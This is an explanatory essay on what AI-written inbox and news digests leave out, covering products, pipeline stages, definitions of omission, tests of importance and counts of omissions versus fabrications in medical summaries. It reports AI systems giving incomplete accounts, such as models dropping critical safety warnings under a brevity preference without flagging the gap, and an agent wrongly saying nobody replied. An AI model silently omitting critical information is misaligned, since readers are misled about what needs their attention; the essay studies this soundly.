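# What AI digests leave out: measuring omissions and their effect on attention

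## How AI digests choose what to show

An AI digest is a short briefing that an AI system writes from many messages or articles, usually on a schedule and without a new request each time. It may draw on a person's email, calendar, work chat or news, which it condenses into a few lines for the start of the day. *Claude Duet*, Anthropic's product page for an AI assistant it launched in October 2026, shows a five-line sample for the owner of a growing chain of cafés. The first line is about hiring: a candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m., and invitations for the day's finalists are ready to send. The other four cover a contract renewal, a health permit, a meeting with investors and a weekend of wrong delivery orders.

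A five-line digest of a business owner's inbox has to leave messages out. Most of what it leaves out is unimportant, such as receipts, newsletters and threads that other people have already settled. But a digest can fail its reader even if it contains no fabrications, meaning statements that the source does not support. It can make an omission (an important item that it does not convey) or a misordering (an important item that sits below less important ones). Both are salience errors, or wrong judgments of what matters. A reader who doubts a line can open the message behind it, but to find an omission, the reader has to go through the inbox, which the digest was supposed to make unnecessary.

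### The products

Software that sorts email by importance is more than 25 years old. *AI-Powered Reminders for Collaborative Tasks* (Morrison, Iqbal and Horvitz, 2024) describes Priorities, a 1999 system that learned to choose which unread messages were worth an alert, using cues such as requests for help and the sender's place in the organization. From 2020 to 2023, Microsoft sent users of its Outlook email program a Viva Daily Briefing Email every morning, which used machine learning to find and list promises and requests in their ordinary messages.

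The newer products run on the same general-purpose language models as chatbots. In January 2026 Google announced AI Inbox for Gmail, starting with a group of testers. In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google likens it to "a personalized briefing" of to-dos and news. In May Google added a morning page to its Gemini assistant. According to Google's *Daily Brief*, the page draws on the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and past Gemini chats, and was first offered to paying adult subscribers in the United States.

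The next assistants could act as well as report. Meta launched Muse on September 8 and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent within about six weeks, and about a quarter used the service on any given day. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21. Duet can schedule meetings and build dashboards, but the digest is central to Anthropic's pitch. In *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the company promises a short brief each morning on the most important items, and after that a message "only when something needs your attention".

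### Five stages, and how an item drops out at each

To make a digest, software collects the material, filters out what the reader does not need, ranks what remains, condenses each item to a line or two, and presents the result. In practice, a language model may filter, rank, and condense in a single pass. Treating the stages separately is still useful because an item lost at any stage does not reach the reader, and small losses add up. If each stage keeps 95% of the important items that reach it, all five together keep 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

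The simplest collection failure occurs when an item is in an account the software does not read. Daily Brief reads three sources, all Google's own, so it will omit even an urgent notice that a school sends only through its own app. Duet's product page advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, but the user still has to connect the right ones. Some of what matters at work never reaches any account. One Microsoft employee told Morrison and colleagues that the team mostly just called each other to sort things out.

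An AI agent can also miss messages in an email account it is connected to. *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28* (Livain, 2026) describes an agent that compared a list of open tasks with email every day to flag anything still waiting for an answer. One morning it reported that a thread had gone quiet, although the other side had replied days earlier. The reply was the last of 28 messages, and a search through the email service's programming interface does not return all of a long conversation. Because the model never received the reply, better judgment about importance would not have helped. This is one user's account, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

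A digest can also miss a message because of when it runs. Google generates Daily Brief once each morning and offers no setting for the hour, so a message that arrives just afterwards waits a day to be considered. Shao reports that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, because constant checking would use up the subscriber's quota much faster. If a message is equally likely to arrive at any moment and stays useful for w hours, and checks run every h hours, with w shorter than h, the chance that it expires before a check is 1 − w/h. A message that is useful for two hours therefore has a 50% chance of expiring unseen when checks run every four hours, and about a 92% chance when the digest runs once a day. A reader who relies on the schedule will miss some of these short-lived messages even if every later stage works perfectly.

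Filtering rightly removes most of the material, but the threshold is hard to set because a low one produces a digest nobody wants to read and a high one hides things. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, which describes an agent that follows a team's conversations in the chat program Slack, states that "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." This favors a high threshold, which is sensible in a chat channel because an unwanted interruption bothers everybody in it. The rule is much less obvious for a morning brief, where a needless line takes only a few seconds to read but a missing one can lose the reader a contract.

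The signals a filter uses matter as much as the threshold for showing a message. AI Inbox identifies a user's "VIPs" partly from whom the user emails often, who is in the user's contacts, and what relationships the model can infer from the messages. Google says this lets high-stakes items, such as a bill due tomorrow, rise to the top. These signals work well for family and close colleagues but are weaker for a bank's fraud department or a lawyer on the other side of a deal, who may be writing for the first time. The model has to recognize the stakes of those messages from the text alone.

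The digest ranks the remaining items, and a length limit drops those at the bottom. In a digest of eight lines, an item wrongly ranked ninth is left out entirely. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can make this kind of mistake. Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026) quotes a passage from The Verge in which the company calls Duet an early version that "still might misread a thread or miscalibrate what's urgent". Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, adds that Anthropic wants the preview to reveal such failure modes. These are errors of judgment, and the gap between checks is a separate weakness that better judgment would not fix.

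Even when a digest includes an item, condensing it can drop the important part. According to one line of Anthropic's sample brief, a customer has marked up a $410,000 renewal and wants 60 days to pay, and a summary of the changes is ready. If the customer had also struck out a liability clause, the line would still be true, but the owner would learn about the clause only by opening the summary, and only if the summary mentioned it. Threads carry the same risk because a digest can easily reduce a message with two requests to a line that mentions only one.

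The last step is presentation, and fixed sections set part of a digest's order before the model processes any messages. The sample in Anthropic's *build a daily briefing across your tools* puts dashboard alerts first, then threads that need the user, then tasks due that week. A marketing brief that the user has to review by the next day is on the last line, two headings below a trend in support tickets. The order matters because some people do not read to the end. Several of the Microsoft employees whom Morrison and colleagues interviewed just scrolled through their briefing email.

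How a digest presents items also determines what a reader can check. In Daily Brief, clicking "More" shows where an item came from, but it doesn't reveal the source items that the digest left out. Google also invites feedback and says that the next brief will adapt to it immediately. Users can easily object to an item they found useless, but they can report a missing one only if they learn of it some other way.

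### What users of Microsoft's briefing email valued

The study of the Microsoft email gives the best look at how people used a daily digest, although the system was simpler than today's. Morrison and colleagues interviewed 11 Microsoft employees for about 49 minutes each. For each item in their past briefings, the employees explained what the task was, how much it mattered, and whether and when they had dealt with it. The researchers then surveyed 45 more employees to test what the interviews had suggested. The study covered only the email's section on commitments and follow-ups.

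In the survey, 16 of the 45 people said the email reminded them of things they had forgotten or served as an extra reminder, and 15 of those 16 rated it somewhat or extremely valuable. Twelve complained of inaccurate or outdated information. Nine said it covered things they already knew or had already done, and eight of those nine rated it not valuable.

Microsoft had designed the email to favor tasks likely to be urgent, but people mostly reported forgetting other kinds of tasks. Eleven people named tasks or meetings that weren't very important or urgent, ten named ad hoc requests and meetings, and eight named small jobs such as sending someone a link. People tend to put urgent work on a to-do list anyway. The researchers conclude that designers should reconsider whether to put urgent tasks first or the tasks people are more likely to forget.

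Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers, describes how a conference chair invited him to submit a paper and he promised to think about it. He never put the promise on a to-do list, but the briefing email reminded him of it before the deadline, and the resulting paper won an award. A ranking by urgency would have put the invitation near the bottom on the day it arrived.

The value of a line in a digest depends partly on what the reader would have remembered without it, which people who build or grade digests can't determine from the inbox alone. But the finding does not show that urgent items can safely be placed lower. Forgetting an urgent item does more harm, and people may underreport what they forget because nothing reminds them of a task that slipped and never came up again.

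The study was also limited to Microsoft employees, relied on users' own ratings, and could not include interviews with people who had tried the email and given it up. Its largest gap on omissions is that the researchers asked participants about the tasks the email had shown but did not check the inbox for tasks it had missed. One participant treated the reminders as "almost like a fail-safe" against missing anything, but nobody measured whether they worked as one. Another had noticed that the software overlooked some things and had started writing action items into the body of emails so that the next briefing would include them.

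### An example inbox

An invented example allows an exact comparison of errors. A hundred messages arrive overnight, and the morning digest has room for eight lines. Six of the messages matter, and each has a number, in arbitrary units, for how much harm the reader suffers if they notice it too late. Missing any of the other 94 does no harm.

| Message | Cost if missed | Place in the digest |
|---|---|---|
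| Contract deadline | 100 | Absent |
| Fraud alert from the bank | 80 | Line 6 |
| School pickup moved | 50 | Absent |
| Colleague's question that is blocking their work | 20 | Line 2 |
| Gate change for a flight | 10 | Line 7 |
| Friend's message | 5 | Line 4 |

From top to bottom, the digest's eight lines show a newsletter, the colleague's message, a newsletter, the friend's message, a newsletter, the fraud alert, the gate change and a newsletter.

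Each of the digest's eight lines accurately reports the message behind it. But the digest gives half its space to newsletters and omits the change of school pickup and the contract deadline, which is the most damaging item to miss. It also puts the fraud alert too low, below three newsletters and a note from a friend. All six important messages would have fit in eight lines, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

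A reader can't tell from the digest why it omitted the deadline. The email search may have returned the thread without its latest message, as happened to Livain. The message may have come from a lawyer who had never written before, and the filter may have classed it as routine business. Or the deadline may have ranked ninth, too low to be included. These failures need different fixes, since a better ranking model wouldn't help if the search never returned the message.

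## What counts as an omission

The example digest leaves out 92 of the 100 messages, and 90 of those should be left out. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter contrasts summaries with translations. A translation should carry over everything in the original, so any missing sentence is an error, whereas a summary needs only the content that serves its purpose and can become less useful if it includes the rest.

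A digest therefore omits an item if the item is important and the digest does not cover it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries, defines a true omission as a sentence in the patient's record whose importance is labeled 1 (yes) and whose coverage is labeled 0 (no). A grader has to judge both importance and coverage, and can get either one wrong.

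Partial coverage makes it harder to judge whether a summary leaves something out, even though a paraphrase counts as coverage. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), another system for medical summaries, sorts source sentences by whether the summary states them directly, reflects them indirectly or leaves them absent. Only absent sentences are treated as possible omissions. Two doctors who labeled 300 sentences on this scale disagreed on 57, and 33 of those disagreements were over whether a sentence was absent or indirectly reflected.

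A digest probably needs a stricter rule. If a message about a contract sets a deadline of 5 p.m. today, the line "The lawyers sent an update on the contract" indirectly reflects the message but omits the deadline. The useful test is whether the digest conveys what makes the message matter.

A length limit can force a digest to omit messages that matter. If twelve messages matter and the digest has eight lines, it must leave some out unless a line can cover more than one message. These still count as omissions because the reader misses them, but they result from the length limit rather than poor selection. To judge the selection alone, a grader should compare the digest with the best possible eight-line digest.

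### Errors that resemble an omission

A digest can misorder only the items it includes. Someone who reads the whole example digest will still find the fraud alert on line 6, but someone who stops after line 4 will miss it, just as if the digest had omitted it.

To find an omission, a grader starts from the source and checks whether its content appears in the digest. This is the reverse of finding a fabrication, where the grader starts from the digest and looks for support in the source.

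It is harder to decide what counts as an omission when a line is true but lacks a qualifier. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can be supported by its source and still leave out a decision, quantity or condition needed to preserve the source's meaning. News previews can mislead in the same way. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that even large models often miss subtle cases, while models that reason at length catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

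American securities law distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but lacks critical qualifying information. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no special significance. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company that had not discussed a coming international rule that would cap sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, although its subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulfur content close to 3%. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the antifraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

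Whether a digest has omitted something depends partly on whether the grader counts messages or facts. Suppose a line reports that a customer wants 60 days to pay but leaves out that a liability clause was deleted. The line covers the customer's message, but a grader who counts facts would mark the deletion as an omission. Graders should count such half-truths separately because they can give the reader a false belief, and because the reader has a line to click on and check. The court's condition about silence fits digests badly, because readers of a product that promises to show them what needs attention can reasonably take silence to mean that nothing else does.

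A missing item should count as an omission only if it was in an account that the reader had connected. Android Authority reports that Gmail's AI Inbox uses calendar invitations that arrive by email but does not read entries in the Calendar app, so an appointment that the user typed straight into the calendar will be missing. The reader may be just as badly off as with an omission, but the system had no access to the appointment. Under this rule, the reply that Livain's agent never retrieved was an omission because it was in a connected mailbox, but a notice in a school's separate app did not count as one.

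### The competent-human test

Importance is the harder half of the definition. On one account, an item is important if a competent person with the same messages and the same job would have included it. Lin and colleagues define the importance of a sentence in a hospital record as the probability that a clinician would put its content in the summary, and they estimate this from summaries clinicians have already written. Bedi and colleagues also base their labels on a human-written summary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most summarizers before today's language models also learned what to include from human examples.

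A person can apply this test without a theory of what matters, and a second person can check their choices. But the test misses whatever the human writers tended to leave out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything clinically important.

The test is also harder to apply to inbox digests than to hospital summaries. Hospitals have decades of summaries on file, but hardly anyone has an archive of human-written morning briefs for a café owner. A grader could hire someone to write them, but that person wouldn't know that the owner settled the contract by phone yesterday, so the briefs would reflect what a sensible stranger would pick. Using a language model instead doesn't solve the problem, because models' choices match human ratings of importance only weakly.

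### The action test

Decision theory offers another account, in which an item is important if learning it would change what the reader does, and the change would make things better. The standard measure is the value of information:

value of an item = expected result of the best action given the item − expected result, also given the item, of what the reader would have done without it

An item's value is zero if the reader would do the same thing with or without it. An email confirming that a flight is on time scores zero, however prominent the airline makes it, while a gate change scores the loss from walking to the wrong gate. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proves a version of this point for one language model writing to another. Even if the sender learns a great deal about the recipient, it gains nothing if the best message stays the same.

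Reading also takes effort. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that must decide whether to interrupt a user with a question, and weighs the expected gain against the mental effort the question demands. A line in a digest demands less effort than a question, but the effort of reading eight needless lines every morning adds up.

The harms in the example inbox come from this test, since each results from learning something too late. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related definition for customer-service agents, in which information is relevant to a decision if the user probably lacks it and needs it for the next choice. In one of the paper's retail cases, a customer wanted to remove a garden hose from an order. One agent explained that it could cancel only the entire order, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another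 agent left this out, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. A language model played the customer in both conversations, so the case illustrates the definition but doesn't show how people behave. In medicine, the MED-OMIT method similarly weights a missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis.

Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft worked out the version most relevant to email in the late 1990s. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, asked when a computer should interrupt someone about a new message. They began with the cost of acting late, which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later:

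cost of delayed action = max over A of Σ u(A, Hⱼ, t₀) p(Hⱼ | E) − max over A of Σ u(A, Hⱼ, t) p(Hⱼ | E)

Here A is an action, the Hⱼ are the possible states of the world, E is the evidence, and u is how good the outcome is for the user. The message arrives at t₀ and the user reads it at t.

No mail program can list every action open to its user, so the researchers simplified. They sorted messages into classes by how quickly a delay does harm, gave each class a constant rate of loss C, and had software estimate the probability that a message belongs to each class:

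expected cost of delayed review = (t − t₀) × Σ C(Hᵢ) p(Hᵢ | E)

In this formula, the Hᵢ are the classes, and the sum on the right is the message's expected criticality, or expected loss per hour of delay. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being urgent, with a loss of 20 units an hour, and a 90% chance of being routine, with a loss of half a unit an hour. Its expected criticality is 2 + 0.45, or 2.45 units an hour. If the user will not look at the inbox for another six hours, the expected loss from waiting is 14.7 units. An immediate alert that causes a loss of 5 units through distraction is worth sending, with a net gain of 9.7 units.

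The example also shows why a message that is probably routine can belong in a digest. A program that sorted messages only by their most likely class would label this one routine and omit it.

Horvitz and colleagues assumed that users would eventually check their inbox, so they treated the loss from not sending an alert as the loss from waiting until then. That assumption is weaker for a digest, which is meant to spare people the inbox. If the reader in the example doesn't open the inbox for three days, the same formula gives a loss of about 176 units. That figure is probably too high, because losses don't keep growing at a constant rate. The researchers note that once a meeting has passed, most of the options are gone and further delay adds less to the loss.

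One of the researchers rated the urgency of 200 messages from three days of email on a scale from 1 to 100, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's estimates. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single rater who had helped build the system, but it shows that such a scale can be applied to real email.

*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a Gmail feature from 2010 that ranks messages by the probability that the user will act on them within a set time, for example by opening them or replying. Google uses this probability as a stand-in for importance because it can observe the actions of millions of people without asking them anything. But a message can prompt a click without changing anything that matters, and the researchers found that many users open a lot of mail that is interesting rather than important.

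Judging a message's importance by whether the user acted on it is a worse shortcut for a digest, because a person who reads only the digest won't act on a message it left out. If the software doesn't account for this, it will treat the inaction as evidence that the message was unimportant, which can make further omissions more likely. Priority Inbox avoided this problem by not learning from messages that the user had no opportunity to see.

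To measure the effect of an omission directly, researchers would give some readers a digest that contains the item, give others the same digest without it, and compare what the two groups do. This is expensive, and it would be wrong to run the experiment on real people's mail when an omission could lead to a lost contract or a missed diagnosis.

### The reflection test

On the last account, an item is important if the reader, after seeing it and thinking calmly about their own aims, would say it belonged in the digest. That judgment can differ from what the reader asked for, because people give instructions such as "keep it short" with a few annoying examples in mind, and software then applies the instruction to everything.

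To measure how much damage this can do, *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five AI models 100 everyday questions about matters such as money, health and safety. Each question had two or three critical items of information, which would change the decision or protect the user, and some optional ones that were safe to omit. Cahyono then added one line to the model's stored notes about the user: "Prefers short, simple answers".

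| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no stated preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers with gaps did not indicate that anything was missing. A short answer could still be complete. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini fit the warning to keep it well away from the house into 23 words.

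Few people who ask for short answers mean to exclude a warning about carbon monoxide. On reflection they would want the warning, so leaving it out is an omission even though the model followed the instruction. Models wrote and checked the study's questions, and only one person, a non-expert, reviewed them. The study also tested answers to questions rather than digests, but a digest likewise applies general preferences to messages the reader has never seen.

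Another part of the study shows that the tests can give very different results. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and state a plan based on the answer it received. Between 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed whatever the stored notes contained, although some notes were missing far more critical items than others. A well-informed reader can fill gaps from general knowledge, so by the action test many of the missing items did not matter to GPT-6 Luna. General knowledge helps much less with an inbox, because it can't tell a reader that a school has moved the pickup point.

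To apply the reflection test, a researcher can show readers the messages their digest left out and ask which ones it should have included. The researcher should ask before anyone knows how things turned out, because after a contract falls through, every message about it will look important. The readers also have to answer for themselves, since a company that decides for them what they would want on reflection can justify almost any selection.

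### Peyrard's theory

None of these tests gives a formula for how an item's importance falls when the reader already knows it. Peyrard (2019), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, supplies one. The theory breaks texts into small units of meaning and describes each text by how much of it each unit takes up. Write s for a unit's share of the summary, d for its share of the source documents, and k for its share of the reader's background knowledge. Three quantities follow:

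- Redundancy = H_max − H, where H = −Σ s log s. H is the summary's entropy, which is highest when the summary spreads its space evenly over all the units, and H_max is that highest value. Repetition lowers H and so raises redundancy.
- Relevance = Σ s log d. This is high when the summary concentrates on what is prominent in the source.
- Informativeness = −Σ s log k. This is high when the summary concentrates on what the reader doesn't know.

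Peyrard then derives an ideal distribution of content. If two units are equally prominent in the source, the less familiar one should get more weight, and if they are equally familiar, the more prominent one should. Together with two technical conditions, these requirements allow only one family of formulas, in which a unit's weight is proportional to d^α / k^β, where d is its prominence in the source and k is its familiarity. The numbers α and β set how much prominence and novelty count. A summary scores higher the closer it comes to this ideal, and apart from a constant, its score equals α × relevance + β × informativeness − redundancy.

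An invented inbox with α and β both set to 1 shows the effect:

| Topic | Share of new messages (d) | Share of background knowledge (k) | d / k | Ideal share of the digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 8.5% |
| Industry news | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 6.5% |
| Contract deadline | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 85% |

The deadline takes up only a tenth of the new messages but gets 85% of the space, because the reader knows almost nothing about it. This is a good result, but an office quiz night would get the same space if it took up as much of the messages and the reader knew as little about it. The formula has no term for harm or for what the reader could do, so it can't replace the action test.

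Peyrard allows for personal interests by giving a low k to whatever the user cares about. A low k then means both "the reader doesn't know this" and "the reader wants this", even though someone who follows a subject closely already knows a lot about it and still wants to read more.

Peyrard tested the theory on news, with single words as the units, and used Kendall's tau to compare its scores with human ratings of summaries from more than 50 systems in each of two years. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The theory reached 0.294 for ordinary summaries, against 0.225 for the best older method. For summaries written for someone who had already read ten earlier articles, which are much closer to a daily digest, it reached 0.211 against 0.205. Setting ties aside, a tau of 0.211 means that the two rankings order about 61% of pairs the same way, compared with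 50% by chance. The theory is useful here mainly because it makes clear that importance depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the source. It is better at explaining why a digest should leave out known news than at choosing what to include.

### Five hard cases

The tests agree about the contract deadline and the newsletters. They come apart on messages like these:

| Case | Competent-human test | Action test | Reflection test |
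|---|---|---|---|
| News the reader already has | Include it, unless the human knows that the reader has it | Leave it out | Leave it out, unless the reader has forgotten it |
| Two dull messages that matter only together | Include them if the human spots the link | Each scores zero alone, but the pair scores high | Include the link |
| An urgent trifle | Usually leave it out | High by loss per hour, low by total loss | Usually leave it out |
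| A message that matters chiefly to its sender | Depends on manners and office custom | Depends on whether the reader's goals include the sender's | Include the colleague, leave out the salesperson |
| A topic the reader avoids but needs | Include it | Include it if the reader could act well on it | Include it, unless the reader has deliberately chosen not to know |

When a reader has already seen a piece of news, it is hard to tell whether they still remember it. Android Authority reports that AI Inbox infers whether a user has looked at a task from signs such as reading, archiving or deleting the email. But people read a request, mean to answer it and forget. Peyrard's background knowledge can account for forgetting in principle, because k represents how strongly something is present in the reader's memory, but a record of which emails the reader opened is a poor estimate of k.

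Two messages can matter together even if neither matters alone. Suppose one message moves a client presentation to Thursday at 2 p.m. and another announces a power cut in the client's building on Thursday afternoon. The reader is free at 2 and doesn't work in that building, so neither message alone changes anything. Together they mean the presentation will have no projector. Software that scores messages one at a time and adds up the results will miss this. Horvitz and colleagues treated messages as independent, and warned that this could overstate the value of several messages on the same subject. Here it understates the value. Checking every pair is possible, since 100 messages make only 4,950 pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly for groups of three or more. A person who grades a digest should list the clash as the important item, and give credit only if the digest conveys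 it.

"Cost of delay" can mean loss per hour or total loss, and the two can rank an urgent trifle differently. A message about free pastries in the office kitchen until 10 a.m. loses all its value within an hour or two, while a form due in 30 days loses nothing today. Ranking by loss per hour puts the pastries first, which is harmless if the form will appear in a later digest. But many digests cover only what is new since the last one, so a message left out once may never be included. The delay then lasts until the reader finds the form some other way, perhaps after the deadline, so total loss is the better guide.

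In the fourth case, a colleague can't continue without an answer and a salesperson would like one. Both messages matter mostly to their senders. If the action test were based only on the reader's convenience, the digest would drop both, and most readers would be ashamed of that. The test also has to cover the people and duties the reader cares about, which only the reader can identify.

A user might avoid debt notices or letters about test results. The action test can then give two answers, depending on whether it considers the best action or the likely one. Horvitz and colleagues compare the best actions available, so a debt notice scores high if paying now would prevent a penalty. Priority Inbox predicts what the user will actually do. A user who never opens letters about debt would lead it to rank them as unimportant, and the people who most need the notice would be the least likely to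 see it. A digest should respect a considered choice not to know something, such as the result of a genetic test, but a general remark about finding money stressful isn't such a choice. When Cahyono described the user to the models as anxious and bad with numbers, without asking for shorter answers, three of the five left out critical items more often than when they were given irrelevant notes of the same length.

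The best standard combines the action and reflection tests. An item is important to the extent that learning it in time would help the reader better achieve goals they would endorse on reflection, given what they already know and what else is in the digest. The competent-human test is the easiest way to estimate this, and it works best when the human knows the reader well.

### Is importance too subjective to score?

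A skeptic can still object that the score will depend on who gives it. Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, told Fortune (2026) that everyone has a different version of the ideal email assistant. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users disagreed about which mail was important, how much of it they wanted to see, and whether a missed message was worse than a false alarm. Even professionals with a shared purpose disagree. When Lin and colleagues asked two doctors to review 250 possible omissions from hospital summaries, at least one doctor confirmed 141 of them, but both confirmed only 71.

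Much of this evidence shows that importance is personal, but it isn't arbitrary. If people's judgments followed no pattern, learning about a particular user would not help to predict them, and at Google it did. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand as important or not, a single model for everyone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding a personal model for each user cut the error to 38%, and adding a personal threshold cut it to 31%. These messages were unusually difficult, because people mostly mark mail that the software has misjudged. An error rate of 31% is still high, but the drop shows that users' judgments follow some pattern that can be measured.

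The doctors also disagreed less than it seems. Counting the 109 of 250 candidates that both judged not to be meaningful omissions, they gave the same verdict on 72% of the list. Software had picked those candidates as the likeliest omissions, which left few easy cases, and neither doctor had treated the patients. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians judge omissions in complete documents. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two people flag exactly the same items and 0 when they flag none of the same items. The clinicians scored 0.85 on summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 on notes from conversations between doctors and patients. This much agreement is enough to tell a good summarizer from a bad one, but perhaps not to separate two that are nearly equal.

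The objection does rule out a universal score. Anyone who claims that a digest includes 90% of important items needs to specify who judged importance and by which test. If several people judged, the claimant should also report how often the judges agreed, since no one can expect a digest to match them more closely than they match each other.

Judges will always disagree about some inboxes. In Peyrard's theory, the entropy of the ideal distribution measures this. When entropy is low, a few items are far more important than the rest, so almost any sensible judge will pick them. If many items are about equally important, entropy is high and many different digests are about equally good. Judges will disagree most about high-entropy inboxes, but a wrong choice there also matters least to the reader.

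## How often AI summaries omit, compared with how often they invent

Researchers who evaluate AI summaries in hospitals increasingly regard omissions as more common than fabrications. Lin and colleagues call omissions the most common failure and cite two reviews by doctors. One recorded 46 omissions and 5 fabrications, while the other found omissions in 47% of summaries and fabrications in 42%. Omissions are probably more common, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers count, and nearly all the evidence comes from medicine.

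### Three counts of both errors

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the nine-to-one result. It studied a tool that summarizes patients' charts at UC San Diego Health. Ten doctors tried the tool on recent records in 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments into categories, including missing information (46) and fabricated or wrong information (5). One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarized. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe.

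Nobody asked the doctors to check every line, so these counts include only what they noticed and wrote down. The tool was also primitive. It used OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the notes and summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, and one doctor complained that the tool had room for only two notes. Some of these comments also describe omissions, caused by a failure to collect the notes rather than a bad choice among them.

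In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary section by section. Of the 100 summaries, 47 omitted something relevant, such as a worry that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol, and 42 contained fabrications. Ten contained inaccuracies, a separate category for facts that were correct in the note but wrong in the summary.

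Omissions may not be more common than fabrications here. An inaccuracy is also a statement that the source does not support, so it is reasonable to count it as a fabrication. Between 42 and 52 summaries then contain a fabrication, depending on how many contain both kinds of error. But the experiment itself caused some of the fabrications. Software had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 filled the gaps 15 times. In one case it wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. If we leave out those 15 and count individual errors instead of summaries, the researchers' categories add up to 64 omissions and 43 fabrications and inaccuracies.

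The most detailed count is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 450 resulting clinical notes. For each note, two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence, then looked for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. They found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained fabrications, and that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were relevant but left out.

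### One set of errors, several ratios

By those percentages, omissions are a little more than twice as common as fabrications. But one percentage is a share of the transcripts and the other is a share of the notes, which are much shorter. To compare the number of errors, the ratio of the rates has to be multiplied by the ratio of the lengths:

omissions ÷ fabrications = (omission rate ÷ fabrication rate) × (source sentences ÷ summary sentences)

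For Asgari and colleagues this is 2.35 × 3.8, or about 9. The same data can therefore support very different headlines:

| Unit | Omissions | Fabrications | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 2.3 |
| Errors per note | 3.8 | 0.42 | 9.0 |
| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| Notes with at least one error, if errors fell at random | 98% | 35% | 2.8 |

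The last row is a calculation rather than a finding. An average transcript had 110 sentences, and with a 3.45% chance of an omission at each, almost every note would have at least one. Omissions probably cluster in some notes, so the true share is likely to be lower. Even so, the 3.45% doesn't show a much better result than the 47% of Williams and colleagues, because the first figure is per sentence and the second is per summary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in what researchers counted could explain much of that range.

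Digest readers most need to know what share of the important items is missing, and none of these figures measures that. The 49,590 transcript sentences include everything the doctor and patient said, relevant or not. If only a fifth of the sentences mattered, the notes missed about 17% of what mattered. Counting sentences can also exaggerate omissions, since one symptom described in three sentences can count as three omissions.

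The "major" errors in the table are those that could change a diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Fabrications were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more numerous that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, rated omissions as more harmful on average, at 0.67 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, against 0.42 for fabrications, though the single most dangerous error was the invented stroke. It isn't safe to assume that either kind of error is typically more harmful than the other.

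### What moves the rates

Omission counts depend on what the reviewer thinks belongs in the summary. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers by AI models and human experts to questions about cancer research papers. It counted anything that the experts included and the model did not as an omission. Across 75 answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68 omissions and no fabrications. But the model also made 51 points that the papers supported and the experts had left out, which the same rule would count as omissions by the experts. Some of the 68 are surely differences in selection, on which a third person could side with either the experts or the model.

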